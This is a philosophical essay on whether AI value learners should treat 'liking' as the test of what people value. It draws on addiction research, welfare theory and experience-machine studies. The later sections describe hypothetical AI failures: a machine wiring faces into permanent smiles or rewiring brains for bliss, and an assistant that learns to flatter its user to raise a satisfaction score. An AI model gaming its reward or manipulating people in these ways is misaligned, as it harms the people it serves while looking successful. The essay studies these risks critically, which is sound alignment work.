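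Abstaining is difficult partly because the temptation returns so often. Suppose someone feels ten urges a day and has a 99% chance of resisting each one, independent of the others. She has about a 50% chance of getting through a week without giving in (0.99⁷⁰) and about a 5% chance of getting through 30 days. She can therefore resist almost every urge and still be almost certain to relapse within a month.

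Robinson and Berridge ask readers to imagine starvation, in which people dream of food and can hardly look away from it. This conveys how strong an addict's wanting can be, but a starving person is right to want food and will probably enjoy it very much. So the analogy doesn't explain what is wrong with the addict's wanting. To explain that, one has to compare the wanting with, for example, the pleasure she expects or her own judgement of what she should do.

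*Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice*, by the philosopher Richard Holton and Berridge (2013), takes a position between the view that addiction is a disease that removes control and the view that it is an ordinary choice. Against the disease view, Holton and Berridge point out that airline pilots and anaesthetists who have been caught using drugs, and must pass random tests to keep their jobs, are very good at giving up. William James quoted a drinker who said he would cross a room to a keg of rum even if a cannon were firing constantly across it. Holton and Berridge reply that real addicts go round the line of fire or wait for a lull.

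One argument against the ordinary-choice view concerns people who have given up a drug. They have already gone through withdrawal and know better than anyone how bad addiction is. If people decided whether to take drugs by weighing the harms and benefits, former users should be the least likely to take the drug, but they are much more likely to take it than people who have never used it.

Holton and Berridge explain this by two features of addictive desire. It is insulated from facts that would normally weaken a desire, so it can persist even when the person knows the drug is "nasty, damaging, and worthless in every respect". It also works more like an intention than like an ordinary desire. Someone who would like to see the Pyrenees weighs that against the cost of the trip. An addictive desire leads fairly directly to action without this weighing, unless the person stops it. They conclude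 that such desires are very difficult to resist, but not impossible.

One of their examples is doubtful. They say that smokers on a plane control the urge until they land, but if Robinson and Berridge are right about flight attendants, many of them have little urge to control. The pilots are a better example, although people with a well-paid career to protect may find it easier to quit than most.

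If this account is right, the strength of an addictive desire is poor evidence of how much the person values the drug, because the desire didn't arise from her view of the drug's worth and doesn't fade when that view changes. This supports Sotala's suspicion in the case of addiction, but the reason is that the desire doesn't depend on her judgement, whether or not she likes the drug.

### One more game of solitaire

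Wanting without liking also occurs in ordinary life. The philosopher Peter Carruthers describes an example in a draft paper, *Liking versus Wanting*. On writing days he takes breaks to play solitaire, and he often decides that the next game will be the last. If he loses, he finds himself starting another, fully aware of his decision. By then he is no longer enjoying the game, and he doesn't expect to enjoy playing another or even winning it. He isn't avoiding work either, and would quite like to get back to it.

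Carruthers added a note to his draft asking readers to cite Holton and Berridge's chapter instead, because the two overlap, but his solitaire example is still useful. It separates wanting without liking from wanting that takes over a life, two things that addiction combines. Carruthers has the same kind of unliked wanting as some addicts, but he calls it "a minor nuisance". He leaves open why the addict's version can take over a life. *The Addict in Us All* (2014) uses Robinson and Berridge's theory to argue that addictive desires are the same in nature as many ordinary ones, but are stronger because people acquire them differently.

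Berridge has proposed a narrower test, by which wanting is irrational only if it exceeds even the expected pleasure, or, in terms of the four utilities, if decision utility is higher than predicted utility. Someone who plays another round because he expects it to be fun, and is then bored, has only made a wrong prediction. Carruthers's last game meets this test for irrationality, as do Anna's scrolling and the cocaine users' continued pressing for a dose they called worthless. The cocaine users felt no conflict about it, and many didn't know they were pressing, so wanting can be irrational in this sense without being a compulsion in any ordinary sense.

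The test sorts these cases better than the liking criterion because it distinguishes disappointments from urges. But it measures wanting only against pleasure. A novelist may strongly want to finish a book that she expects to be miserable to write and to bring her little joy afterwards. By this test her wanting is irrational, although she may have excellent reasons for it. The test is reasonable for activities whose point is pleasure, such as solitaire or a video app, but much less so for others.

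### Compulsion without much wanting

The word "compulsion" has its clearest medical use in obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), where the pattern is often quite different from wanting without liking. A man with OCD might wash his hands forty times a day because he is terrified of germs. He doesn't enjoy it, and soap doesn't attract him the way the smell of a bar attracts a drinker. His washing is a textbook compulsion, but it may involve neither liking nor much wanting.

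Not all OCD fits this description. Heinz and colleagues had contrasted people with OCD, who repeat some behaviour because it relieves anxiety, with drinkers, who drink partly for pleasure. In reply, Ersche's *Defending and defining compulsive behaviour in addiction* (2024) adds that hoarding in OCD is rewarding in itself. Robinson and Berridge think that motivational compulsion also occurs in OCD, and suggest that the mechanism behind the rats' return to the shock rod may contribute. That is speculation, but even if it is right for some patients, relief from dread is enough to explain the hand-washing.

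So a compulsion can lack liking and wanting, and it can also include both, as in the drinkers whose enjoyment stayed high for ten years. Lack of liking is therefore not necessary for compulsion. It isn't sufficient either, as the solitaire shows. Three other marks are more informative:

- *Persistence against judgement.* The person keeps doing it although she thinks she shouldn't. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who wants not to want the drug, is the standard example. This mark is essential to an undesired compulsion, but it also covers a good deal of ordinary weakness, including the extra game of solitaire.
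- *Insensitivity to outcomes.* The behaviour changes less than it should when it brings less reward or more harm. This is a matter of degree, since even severe addictions respond to some incentives. Mármol Contreras, Sanchez Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Frustration brake failure hypothesis of substance use disorders*, suggest that in some addicted people frustration no longer reduces motivation, so obstacles that would make others give up have little effect. They acknowledge that no clinical study has tested this directly.
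- *Distress.* The person becomes anxious or frustrated when something prevents the behaviour. Carruthers uses this to distinguish addiction from habit, because stopping in the middle of reciting the alphabet upsets nobody. But people also feel distress when they lose something they rightly value, so distress alone proves little.

The table applies these marks to four cases, in typical rather than universal form.

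| Case | Liking | Wanting | Against own judgement | Insensitive to outcomes | Distress if prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug user who expects no pleasure | Little or none | Very strong | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Addicted drinker who still enjoys drinking | Yes | Very strong | Often | Partly | Often |
| Washing hands from fear of germs | No | Little or none | Often | Largely | Yes |
| One more game of solitaire | No | Mild | Yes | Hard to say, as little is at stake | Hardly any |

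The liking criterion would exclude the solitaire and admit the drinking, although the drinking is much closer to what worried Sotala. A rule based on the three marks would exclude the drinking and admit the solitaire. It would also have to take into account the person's own view of what she is doing, which the liking criterion leaves out.

Anna's scrolling probably falls somewhere between the solitaire and the drinking, and the fact that she doesn't enjoy the videos isn't enough to show where. An assistant could learn more by asking whether she wishes she scrolled less, noticing whether she stops when she has an early train to catch, and seeing how she feels on an evening when she has left her phone at work.

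## Do desires that bring no enjoyment ever count?

In his second step, Sotala claims that the values people truly care about involve liking, which he offers as an intuition. Philosophers have worked for much longer on the closely related problem of which desires matter to well-being. Many of them accept the desire-satisfaction theory, which says that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she desires. Satisfying some desires seems to do a person no good, so defenders of the theory have to say which ones count. In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood (2019) lists eight restrictions that philosophers have proposed, such as counting only desires about one's own life, or only those one would have with full information, and rejects them all. He asks instead whether the desired thing appeals to the person, which is close to Sotala's idea but not the same.

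### Radios and a morning injection

The philosopher Warren Quinn described a worthless desire in 1993. He imagines being in an odd state that makes him try to turn on any radio he sees is off, though not to hear music, news or anything else. Quinn cannot see that this state gives him even a weak reason to turn on a radio. He writes that it may help to explain what he does, but "it does not make the act sensible".

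Quinn was attacking the view that desires by themselves give people reasons to act. He wasn't attacking a theory of well-being, but Heathwood connects the two with the principle that if something benefits a person, she has a reason to pursue it. So if the radio man has no reason to turn on radios, he can't benefit from doing it.

Quinn gave no argument for his verdict, but Smithies and Weiss supply one in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*. They assume that the radio man acts intentionally, so he will enter a room if he thinks there are radios inside, but not if he thinks somebody has wired them to explosives. Then they ask what he could reasonably conclude from thinking about his behavior. He doesn't feel like listening to the radio, he doesn't enjoy turning it on, and doing so helps neither him nor anyone else. That leaves only his tendency to turn radios on, which he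 would have to infer from watching himself, and merely tending to do something doesn't count in favor of doing it.

The argument also needs the premise that a person has a reason only if she could reasonably come to believe, by reflection, that she has it. Anyone who thinks people can have reasons hidden from them will reject this premise. Smithies and Weiss make it easier to accept by limiting it to reasons that bear on what it is rational to do given one's information. They conclude that the radio man lacks feeling. On their view, a desire gives someone a reason only because it disposes her to feel attracted to a thing or averse to its absence.

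Parfit (1984) gives an example closer to real addiction. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, he offers to improve your life by injecting you with an addictive drug. Every morning you will wake with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, but it becomes very painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour. He will give you all the drug you need, so you needn't worry about that pain. The injection and its after-effects are neither pleasant nor painful, and the rest of your life will stay the same.

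Some desire theories score each desire by its strength, positive if satisfied and negative if frustrated, and add up the scores. Suppose that each morning's injection scores 10, and that your regret at being an addict scores −3 a day. On such a theory, you are 2,555 points better off after a year. Parfit finds this implausible, and adds that you can agree with him without thinking that only pleasure and pain matter.

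Parfit looks for a principle that would exclude an addict's desire each morning for another injection. He could ignore any desire that the person would prefer not to have. But somebody in great pain strongly desires that it stop, and she would prefer not to have that desire, since without it she wouldn't be in pain. The rule would therefore imply that great pain isn't bad for her. Parfit prefers to count only *global* preferences, which concern a whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. You would prefer not to become an addict, and you would go on regretting it afterwards, so on this view the injections don't improve your life, however many mornings you receive them.

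The case therefore supports Sotala's suspicion of some desires, but not his criterion. The reason against the injections is your preference about the kind of life you lead, and such a preference could also favor something you never enjoy. If you preferred, on the whole, a life that included hard and joyless work, Parfit's rule would count that preference.

Tomasik (2014) is blunter. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* is about whether simple learning programs deserve moral concern and, along the way, whether wanting or liking is what matters. Tomasik mentions drug addicts who strongly crave a drug they may not enjoy, and thinks it would be a mistake to side with the cravings. He quotes the psychologist Rick Hanson's remark that "wanting without liking is hell".

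Hanson's remark applies to fewer desires than it seems to. It comes from the conference slides *The Not-Craving Brain* (Hanson, 2011), where the next line is that liking without wanting is heaven. But on the same slide Hanson uses two Buddhist terms to separate craving from wholesome wishes and aspirations, and on the next he recommends positive wants, such as sobriety and love, as a way to crowd out the others. A later podcast episode, *Liking Without Wanting* (Hanson, 2018), uses "liking" and "wanting" to explain the difference between healthy and unhealthy desire. If "wanting" already means unhealthy desire, the remark can't show that a desire is unhealthy because it brings no pleasure.

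Tomasik says that libertarians, economists and some preference utilitarians might disagree, because they think morality is about satisfying preferences and may care about what an agent wants whether or not it brings any pleasure. He is also not sure that liking is enough by itself, and guesses that people would care less about it if it happened without the rest of a mind around it.

### News that never arrives

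People also care about things they will never experience. Parfit imagines that he is an exile who can't communicate with his children. Before he left, he tried to give them a good education, good habits and psychological strength. He never learns that one becomes unemployable because of that education, another has a mental breakdown, and a third becomes a petty thief. One of his strongest desires was to be a successful parent, and he has failed.

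Whether this is bad for the exile depends on the theory. On the view Parfit calls Preference-Hedonism, only features of a life that the person can notice from the inside matter, so the exile has lost nothing. On what Parfit calls the Success Theory, all of a person's preferences about her own life matter, so the exile's life has gone worse than he believes. Parfit argues that a Success Theorist should say the same if the children's lives go wrong only after the exile's death. Death only guarantees that he won't find out, and if his ignorance made no difference while he was alive, it is hard to see why it should after he dies.

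Parfit describes meeting a stranger who has a disease believed to be fatal, and strongly wishing him well. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers. It is implausible that the recovery makes Parfit's own life go better. The Success Theory avoids that result because it counts only desires about one's own life. But it also implies that if an avalanche kills an exile's child, this is not bad for the exile, as long as his parenting had nothing to do with it. Many parents would find that hard to accept, and would say that their child's survival mattered to them at least as much as how well they did as parents.

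The wish to know the truth is similar. Suppose a woman would rather learn that her husband is unfaithful than live happily in ignorance. She doesn't expect to enjoy the news, and it will make her feel worse. Parfit uses the more general desire not to be deceived by other people to separate his two theories. For a Preference-Hedonist, it is enough that she believes her husband is faithful, but for a Success Theorist the belief has to be true.

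Parfit also repeats an example from the philosopher James Griffin, in which someone chose a less pleasant experience because he preferred it. Near the end of his life, Sigmund Freud refused painkilling drugs because he would rather think in torment than be confused and euphoric. Parfit concludes that Freud's life went better if it went as he preferred, and that we shouldn't stretch the word "pleasant" to cover what he chose.

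These cases are decisive against a hedonic target, but a defender of the liking criterion can answer most of them. Sotala used liking as a filter on values, and a value is a concept that covers many situations, so a person's pleasure on some occasions shows that she values the thing, and the value extends to occasions without pleasure. The exile presumably took great pleasure in his children when they were small, so "my children doing well" passes the filter, and the system should then care about it even where he will never see the result. Freud presumably enjoyed thinking clearly for most of his life. The woman may never have enjoyed learning anything unwelcome, but she probably likes understanding what is going on around her.

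The answer is less convincing when hardly any occasion is pleasant. A man who has always found honesty a strain, and has suffered for it each time, may care about it as much as someone who finds it easy. Under the filter, honesty would count as one of the second person's values but not one of his.

### Being drawn to a thing, and merely doing it

In 1969, the philosopher Justin Gosling gave an example that closely resembles Anna's visits to her sick friend. After a morning's work, Gosling badly wants to go for a walk in the fresh air. Then a note arrives from an acquaintance who depends on his company and is deeply depressed. With a sinking heart, Gosling goes to see him. Asked later, he would say that he did not want to visit the man at all. But someone else could fairly object that nobody forced him, so he must have wanted to visit more than he wanted to walk.

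Both statements sound true, yet they contradict each other. Heathwood infers that "want" and "desire" have two senses. In the *behavioral* sense, a person desires whatever she is disposed to try to bring about, so she desires to do everything she does voluntarily, and her strongest desire is for whatever she would choose. In the *genuine-attraction* sense, she desires a thing if it appeals to her and she feels at least some enthusiasm for it, so she can do something she has no desire to do, as Gosling did. Heathwood argues that only genuine attraction bears on well-being.

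Heathwood's two senses of desire don't match the distinction between wanting and liking. A craving is wanting at its strongest, but he counts it as genuine attraction because the person feels it with gusto. A thing can also attract someone without pleasing her, since she may never get it or may find it disappointing when she does. Heathwood discusses a man who takes a drug to feel relaxed and feels nothing. If only the relaxed feeling attracted him, he has gained nothing. But a recovering heroin addict may have come to find the preparation and the needle appealing in themselves. He then benefits slightly from the ritual even if the high never comes, though he probably loses overall, because he also hoped for the high and finds it repellent that he gave in.

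Attraction may be closer to liking than this suggests. Heathwood believes that a person who finds something appealing while she thinks it is happening thereby takes pleasure in it, though his argument doesn't depend on this. If so, she gets some pleasure from every attraction she knows is satisfied. This is pleasure *in* a state of affairs, such as one's candidate winning an election, and nobody has shown that it always involves the reaction Berridge measures in rats.

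Heathwood's distinction excludes the desire to turn on radios, since doing so holds no appeal for the man who does it. It also excludes the desire for Parfit's injections if, as Heathwood reads the case, the addict looks forward to them without enthusiasm. If the injections do appeal to the addict every morning, Heathwood accepts that they benefit him even though he wishes he weren't addicted. He compares them to a new food or hobby, since Parfit stipulates that the addiction has none of the features that make real addiction harmful. Anyone who agrees with Parfit about global preferences will think this is the wrong answer.

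Under this distinction, the exile's longing for his children to do well also counts, because it is a clear case of attraction. Heathwood doesn't exclude desires about other people, since a devoted fan benefits when her team wins. But he leaves it to another paper to explain whether a person benefits from something she never learns about. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* defends a rival view, on which she benefits only if she is aware, at the same time, that she desires something and that it is so. On that view, the exile's longing is the right kind of desire, but his children's success after his death can't benefit him.

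So far the distinction does what Sotala needs. Its costs appear with duty, prudence and remote dangers:

- *Duty.* You and a friend both crave the last slice of pizza. You say that you are full, and the friend eats it. You never regret this, but you crave the slice all evening. Heathwood says you acted against your own interest, because only the pizza attracted you.
- *Prudence.* A smoker gives up cigarettes and spends a month resisting constant cravings. The cravings count and his resolve doesn't, so he has a bad month. If he then dies of an unrelated brain aneurysm, he would have been better off smoking.
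- *Remote dangers.* At a museum, a woman called Lois overhears somebody say how horrible it would be if a dinosaur ate you, and agrees. She would pay more to avoid that than almost anything else she thinks of that day. But she knows that dinosaurs are extinct, so the thought leaves her cold, and she is no better off than if she had heard nothing.

Heathwood accepts all three results, and they are reasonable as claims about what benefits these people. He adds that real people often feel sympathy for a friend, or would feel guilty about taking the slice, and that these feelings are also attractions and aversions. If you have enough of them, giving the slice away could be in your own interest.

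The results are much less plausible as claims about what these people *value*. The smoker values his health, or he wouldn't have put himself through the month. Lois prefers to stay alive, and most people have similarly calm preferences about fires and floods, which they rarely think about. An assistant that registered only felt attraction would treat Lois as indifferent to a fire in her house until she smelled smoke.

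The behavioral category also includes people who differ in an important way. The radio man and Gosling both act without feeling drawn to what they do, but Gosling could explain at once that he is going because the man relies on him, whereas the radio man can give no reason for what he does. In Smithies and Weiss's example, the radio man asks whether turning on radios helps anyone else before he decides that there is no point in it. Their thesis concerns reasons that come from desires, and it leaves room for reasons that come from another person's need. So the radio man's desire is discredited both because it brings no enjoyment and because he can't see any good in turning on radios, for himself or for others.

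### Liking the thought of it

Sotala's possible reply about Anna's visits, that the thought of being a loyal friend is pleasant, would also cover Gosling's visit. Wentworth (2025) gives the best recent statement of a view like this in the blog post *Human Values ≠ Goodness*. He treats a person's values as roughly whatever gives her a feeling of "yumminess" or yearning when she imagines it. His examples include a great night of dancing and a mathematical theory of how minds work inside. He contrasts these values with goodness, which he defines as the messages people pass around about what others should value.

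A commenter on the post offered a counterexample. He values helping sick friends, and he has considered and endorsed that value. But when he thinks about shopping for a sick friend and driving over to leave the groceries on the doorstep, he feels no yumminess at all and mostly finds it annoying. He wrote that someone could reply that helping sick friends isn't really one of his values, but that this would be a fairly unusual use of the word "value".

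The drive annoys him, but he may be glad to think of his friend having something to eat. *Attraction, Description and the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Welfare* proposes that a desire counts toward a person's well-being if something about its object attracts them. The desire behind the grocery trip would then count, and the one behind Anna's Thursdays probably would too, provided she can find anything appealing in the thought of her friend having company.

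But this rule has the same weakness as Sotala's wider test, because cravings pass it too. Something about a cigarette attracts the smoker, and something about the needle attracts the recovering addict. Nearly everything people pursue has some feature they like to think about. This is especially true of what they crave, since a craving often consists largely of vivid, attractive thoughts about the drug.

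Wentworth more or less accepts this. In the discussion under his post, he said that drugs such as heroin can already overwrite a person's values. People usually have good reason, by their current values, to avoid that, but once it has happened, he sees no particular reason, from the person's own point of view, to undo it. Another commenter asked about someone who enjoys torturing animals after everybody has taught him that it is wrong. Wentworth answered that the man might refrain for practical reasons, such as keeping his friends, and conceded that if nearly all humans enjoyed it, then by their own values they should do it.

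One could tighten the test by requiring that the person enjoy either the action or its result. That excludes the craving of the smoker who hates every cigarette. But it also excludes the desire to deliver the groceries, since the commenter leaves the bags on a doorstep and drives home annoyed, and the desire to give away the pizza you still crave. An intermediate test might admit most duties and exclude most cravings, but no fact about pleasure justifies choosing it. Whoever chose it would be relying on a prior view that loyalty is a value and the craving isn't, which the liking criterion was supposed to establish.

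Unpleasant feelings don't distinguish Anna from Parfit's addict either. Anna may go on Thursdays partly because she would feel guilty if she stayed at home. We could then describe her as averse to neglecting her friend, and Heathwood would count that aversion. But the addict is also averse to missing his injection, once the hour is up and the pain begins. Many people would also deny that they visit a sick friend to avoid guilt. They would say they feel guilty because they already think the friend matters.

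### What is good for Anna, and what matters to her

Most of these philosophers are asking what makes a person's life go well *for her*, but a value can concern somebody else. Raibley (2013), in *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, points out that people care about things other than their own welfare, and may even envy a life for its beauty or moral goodness without thinking that it went well for the person who lived it. In Heathwood's example, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless you divert it onto the track where you are standing. You pull the lever because each of the five matters as much as you do. You have acted on your values but have not done what was best for you.

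Theories that ignore this difference have trouble with self-sacrifice. Suppose a person benefits whenever she realizes something she values. Then someone who gives up her career to care for her mother, because she values doing so, has benefited, and it becomes difficult to explain why her choice was a sacrifice. Raibley favors a theory of well-being on which it is good for people to realize their values through their own activity. He treats the problem as a serious objection to this theory and revises the theory to meet it.

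His account of valuing is useful even to someone who rejects the rest. He holds that people value something when they have a stable positive attitude to it for its own sake and identify with that attitude, so that they take it to represent who they are and treat it as a justification for acting. The attitude may be liking, enjoying, caring about or esteeming the thing. Some feeling or emotion is a large part of it, though not necessarily pleasure. This definition excludes the radios, as well as two examples of his own, the urge to knock down icicles and the compulsion to wash one's hands. It includes the commenter's errands if the commenter cares about his friends, even if the driving annoys him.

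The second step of Sotala's argument can therefore mean two things. One is that what is good *for* a person usually involves her enjoying it, or at least finding it appealing. This is plausible, and Heathwood's cases support something like it. The other is that whatever matters *to* a person involves her enjoying it, which is much less plausible because the exile's children and the five workers matter to people who will gain nothing from their survival.

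A value learner is meant to learn what matters to people. In Soares's example, a system is told to cure cancer. The people who set the task care what happens to the test subjects, and not only because they would feel bad if the subjects were harmed. A system that had learned only what was good for its operators would have learned nothing about the test subjects except that harming them might upset someone. Sotala hoped to capture values such as autonomy, which people can also want for others.

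Information about a person's own good is still valuable to such a system, especially for something like Anna's free time, where her enjoyment is much of the point. If she asks for help planning a pleasant weekend, the system has good reason not to suggest visiting the hospital, which she finds grim. But it shouldn't drop her Thursday visits for that reason, because she doesn't make them for her own sake. An assistant that assumed whatever Anna valued was good for her could make the opposite mistake. It might fill her week with visits to every sick person she knew and, since she approved of each one, never notice that she was worn out.

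## Is liking safe as the only target?

The main objection to liking so far has been that it leaves out things people care about, such as Anna's visits to her friend. Another worry is what a capable machine might do to people if liking were its only target. Researchers have argued about this since at least 2001, mostly about a hedonic target, where the machine tries to increase pleasant feeling itself. Sotala's criterion instead picks out the things people take pleasure in, so some of the objections don't apply to it. Others do, and cruel pleasures are a bigger problem for it than for a hedonic target.

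### Rewarding a machine for human happiness

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made an early proposal of this kind in *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001). He rejected fixed laws for robots because laws are ambiguous, and he pictured a "super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". A machine that learns needs something to reinforce its behavior, as food and pain do for animals, and he wanted this to be human happiness. Simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build this learned ability permanently into more intelligent machines, which would also learn to predict future happiness.

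Hibbard himself recognized that a machine that maximizes average happiness may gain from the deaths of unhappy people. If three people score 8, 8 and 2, the average is 6, and it rises to 8 when the third person dies. He later suggested counting the dead as maximally unhappy. If that means a score of 0, the death lowers the average to about 5.3.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, saw another problem. In a 2006 draft book chapter, he asked whether Hibbard's machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard (2006) answered by email that a superintelligence would recognize human expressions better than any person does, and "will certainly not be fooled" by such pictures. In *Reply to AIRisk*, he added that Yudkowsky's scenario required a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human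 face.

Yudkowsky responded in *Magical Categories* (2008) that it is easy to tell two things apart but hard to classify them as the programmers intended. Suppose the programmers label pictures of smiling people as positive examples, and pictures of frowns, cats and boats as negative ones. The rules "smiling people" and "anything with the shape of a smile" both fit these labels. Only an example such as a molecular smiley face would show which rule the programmers meant, and nobody would think to include one.

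An enormous number of rules can fit the same examples. A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A rule for recognizing smiles gives a yes or no for each image, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible rules. Each labeled image rules out half of those that remain, so examples alone would single out one rule only after the machine had seen every possible image. Real systems learn from far fewer because they favor some rules over others, and Yudkowsky worries that they may favor the wrong ones. He retells a story, possibly untrue, about a neural network that was supposed to spot camouflaged tanks. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

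Hibbard (2006) replied in a later email that people constantly rely on classifying things the same way as each other, and that a machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to do the same. By then he wanted the machine to keep relearning how to recognize happiness, instead of having that ability permanently built in. He still thought its basic goal should be collective, long-term human happiness.

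Progress in image recognition has favored Hibbard's side of the argument. Current image models easily distinguish a drawing of a smiley from a photograph of someone laughing, although nobody wrote them a rule for it. But a model that sorts ordinary pictures well can still misclassify pictures that another program found by searching for high scores. A powerful machine rewarded for smiles would be running that kind of search.

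Yudkowsky also has an objection that applies even if the machine's idea of a human smile matches ours perfectly. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it seems to work. Once it is powerful enough, it can wire people's faces into permanent smiles. Yudkowsky wrote in a 2006 email that by then it would be too late to correct the machine, because people's frowns would count for little against a vast number of manufactured smiles.

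### The shortest route to pleasure

A machine that measured pleasure in the brain wouldn't mistake a forced smile for pleasure, but Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) explain in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* why pleasure would still be an unsafe target. They imagine an all-powerful genie that literally enforces whatever moral principles you give it. If you tell it to maximize pleasure, it might fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the most pleasant experience possible.

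They also use Berridge's research to consider a machine that has to please human beings. He and his colleagues argue that sensations aren't pleasant in themselves, and that the brain's hedonic hotspots add pleasure to them as a "gloss". The machine could therefore use drugs or surgery to add the maximum gloss to every sensation. It could also restructure people's brains to make them feel bliss while lying motionless on the ground, which is easier to arrange than a good life. The research that distinguishes liking from wanting thus also suggests how someone could produce liking without any of the things people now like.

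Simple goals other than pleasure can go wrong too. A machine told to minimize suffering might painlessly kill everyone. One told to satisfy people's desires might rewire people to desire nothing except lying on the ground. Muehlhauser and Helm expect this partly because people's actual desires are inconsistent and conflict with other people's, so no machine could satisfy them all. The same problem arises for any goal that a machine can reach more easily by changing people than by helping them.

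Muehlhauser and Helm assume that the genie is powerful and literal. An assistant on Anna's phone is neither, but a milder version of the problem could still arise. If a company scores the assistant by how Anna says she feels each evening, the assistant may learn that flattering her raises the score more easily than getting her to play the piano.

The liking criterion avoids the pleasure scenarios, just as it favors the piano over a pill that would give Anna the same pleasure. It has more trouble avoiding the scenario about desires, because a machine could change what Anna likes and then supply it.

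Yudkowsky's essay *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* questions a view close to the liking criterion, that only happiness has value. The futurist Greg Stock had told him that pills would one day simulate the joy of scientific discovery and be more fun than the real thing. Yudkowsky thought this was possible and said he would make sure never to take them. He accepts that people usually do what makes them happy, and that happiness may be the most important result of their actions. But it is much harder to show that no other result matters.

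Yudkowsky thinks a discovery has its full value only if somebody really discovers something and somebody takes joy in it. He wouldn't value a screensaver that produced beautiful pictures in a room where nobody saw them. His view is stricter than the liking criterion in one respect, because it requires joy in each particular case. Under the liking criterion, someone who generally enjoys discovery can value a discovery she never hears about.

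He also cares whether people reached a situation by their own efforts or someone secretly arranged it for them, even if they never find out. An AI that aimed only at what people like would probably still protect this kind of freedom for most people, since they have enjoyed making their own decisions. It would not protect it for someone who has always found decisions a burden.

### Would people choose the machine?

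In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. His examples in a 1989 version include writing a great poem and bringing about world peace. If pleasant experience were all that mattered, everyone should plug in for life. Nozick thought we would refuse, and concluded that something besides our experiences matters to us.

Most people refuse to plug in. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 84% of participants in one study were averse to it, as were 71% in a later one. But people may refuse because they don't want to give up the life they have, not because they value reality.

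De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, tested this by reversing the story. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's retelling, a man comes to your door, says there has been a mistake and your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks if you want to be unplugged. De Brigard asked 72 American undergraduates, in three groups of 24. Of those told nothing about their real life, 54% would unplug, compared with 13% of those told they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison and 50% of those told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. If people refuse Nozick's machine because they value reality, far more of the students should have chosen to unplug. De Brigard concluded that people mostly prefer the status quo, and that their refusal isn't evidence that they value contact with reality.

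That conclusion goes further than his results. The students in the first group had no reason to expect more pleasure outside, and would have lost everyone they knew. Anyone who cared only about pleasure and familiarity should have stayed, yet 13 of the 24 chose to leave. Some may just have been curious, but reality seems to have mattered to many of them. The prison group shows that people won't accept just any life for the sake of reality, but Nozick didn't need to claim that they would. The groups were also small, and the difference between 54% and 50% is one student.

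Dan Weijers had suspected the same bias and warned in an early paper, *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, that such biases can skew people's answers to stories like Nozick's. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2014), he changed the story step by step and measured how many people still preferred reality. In the last version, participants advised a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, so neither choice was the status quo.

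| Version of the choice | Preferred reality | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's story | 84% | |
| Choosing for oneself, with fewer distractions, such as doubts about whether the machine works | about 68% | −16 points |
| Choosing for a stranger | about 56% | −12 points |
| Choosing for a stranger with no status quo | about 44% | −12 points |

Weijers concluded that the last version gives no strong evidence for or against the theory that only mental states matter to well-being. The status quo explains only 12 of the 40 points. People may also accept a pleasant illusion for a stranger that they would refuse for themselves, so the 12 points for choosing on someone else's behalf may not come from removing a bias.

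Philosophers use these studies to decide whether pleasure is the only thing good for people, but a value learner has to find out what particular people care about. If 44% of people would choose reality even in Weijers's most neutral version, a machine that aimed only at pleasure would override the preferences of many people. An attachment to the status quo can also be a value rather than a mistake, as when a woman wouldn't exchange her husband for a slightly more agreeable one.

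De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds the example of Second Life, an online virtual world where users find meaning and fulfillment. But they meet real people there, unlike someone alone in Nozick's machine.

The liking criterion doesn't send people into the pleasure machine, provided the system understands what they like. Suppose Anna enjoys playing duets with friends. She formed her idea of a friend when all her friends were human, so her past enjoyment fits both a concept that includes simulated friends and one that excludes them. Yudkowsky's problem about smiles is the same. To keep Anna out of the machine, the system must apply her concepts to new cases as she would.

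### Yumminess, yearning and heroin

Wentworth's account of values as whatever feels yummy to imagine relies partly on yearning, which *Human Values ≠ Goodness* describes as feeling that one would be more complete with the thing. Yearning is wanting something one doesn't have, so this account brings back the wanting that Sotala had left out. It handles Anna's scrolling well, since she feels nothing when she imagines another night on the app. But an ex-smoker may long for a cigarette he knows he won't enjoy, and by Wentworth's test he values it.

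Yumminess is also stronger for things that are new or missing. One commenter said a new relationship feels much yummier than the same relationship ten years later, though the later one is worth far more to him. Another wrote that some of the things they care about most, such as having a room to sleep in, produce the least feeling. Yumminess also doesn't show how people trade one value against another. A man may have warm feelings about saving his son and about saving ten strangers, but an observer couldn't infer from those feelings whom he would save if he had to choose.

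One reader asked whether our values are the feelings or the real things that trigger them. The question matters because future technology may produce the feelings directly and very easily. Wentworth answered that neither was quite right but that, loosely speaking, he meant the things, and "definitely not the feelings themselves". So the objection about pleasure machines doesn't apply to his account or to Sotala's.

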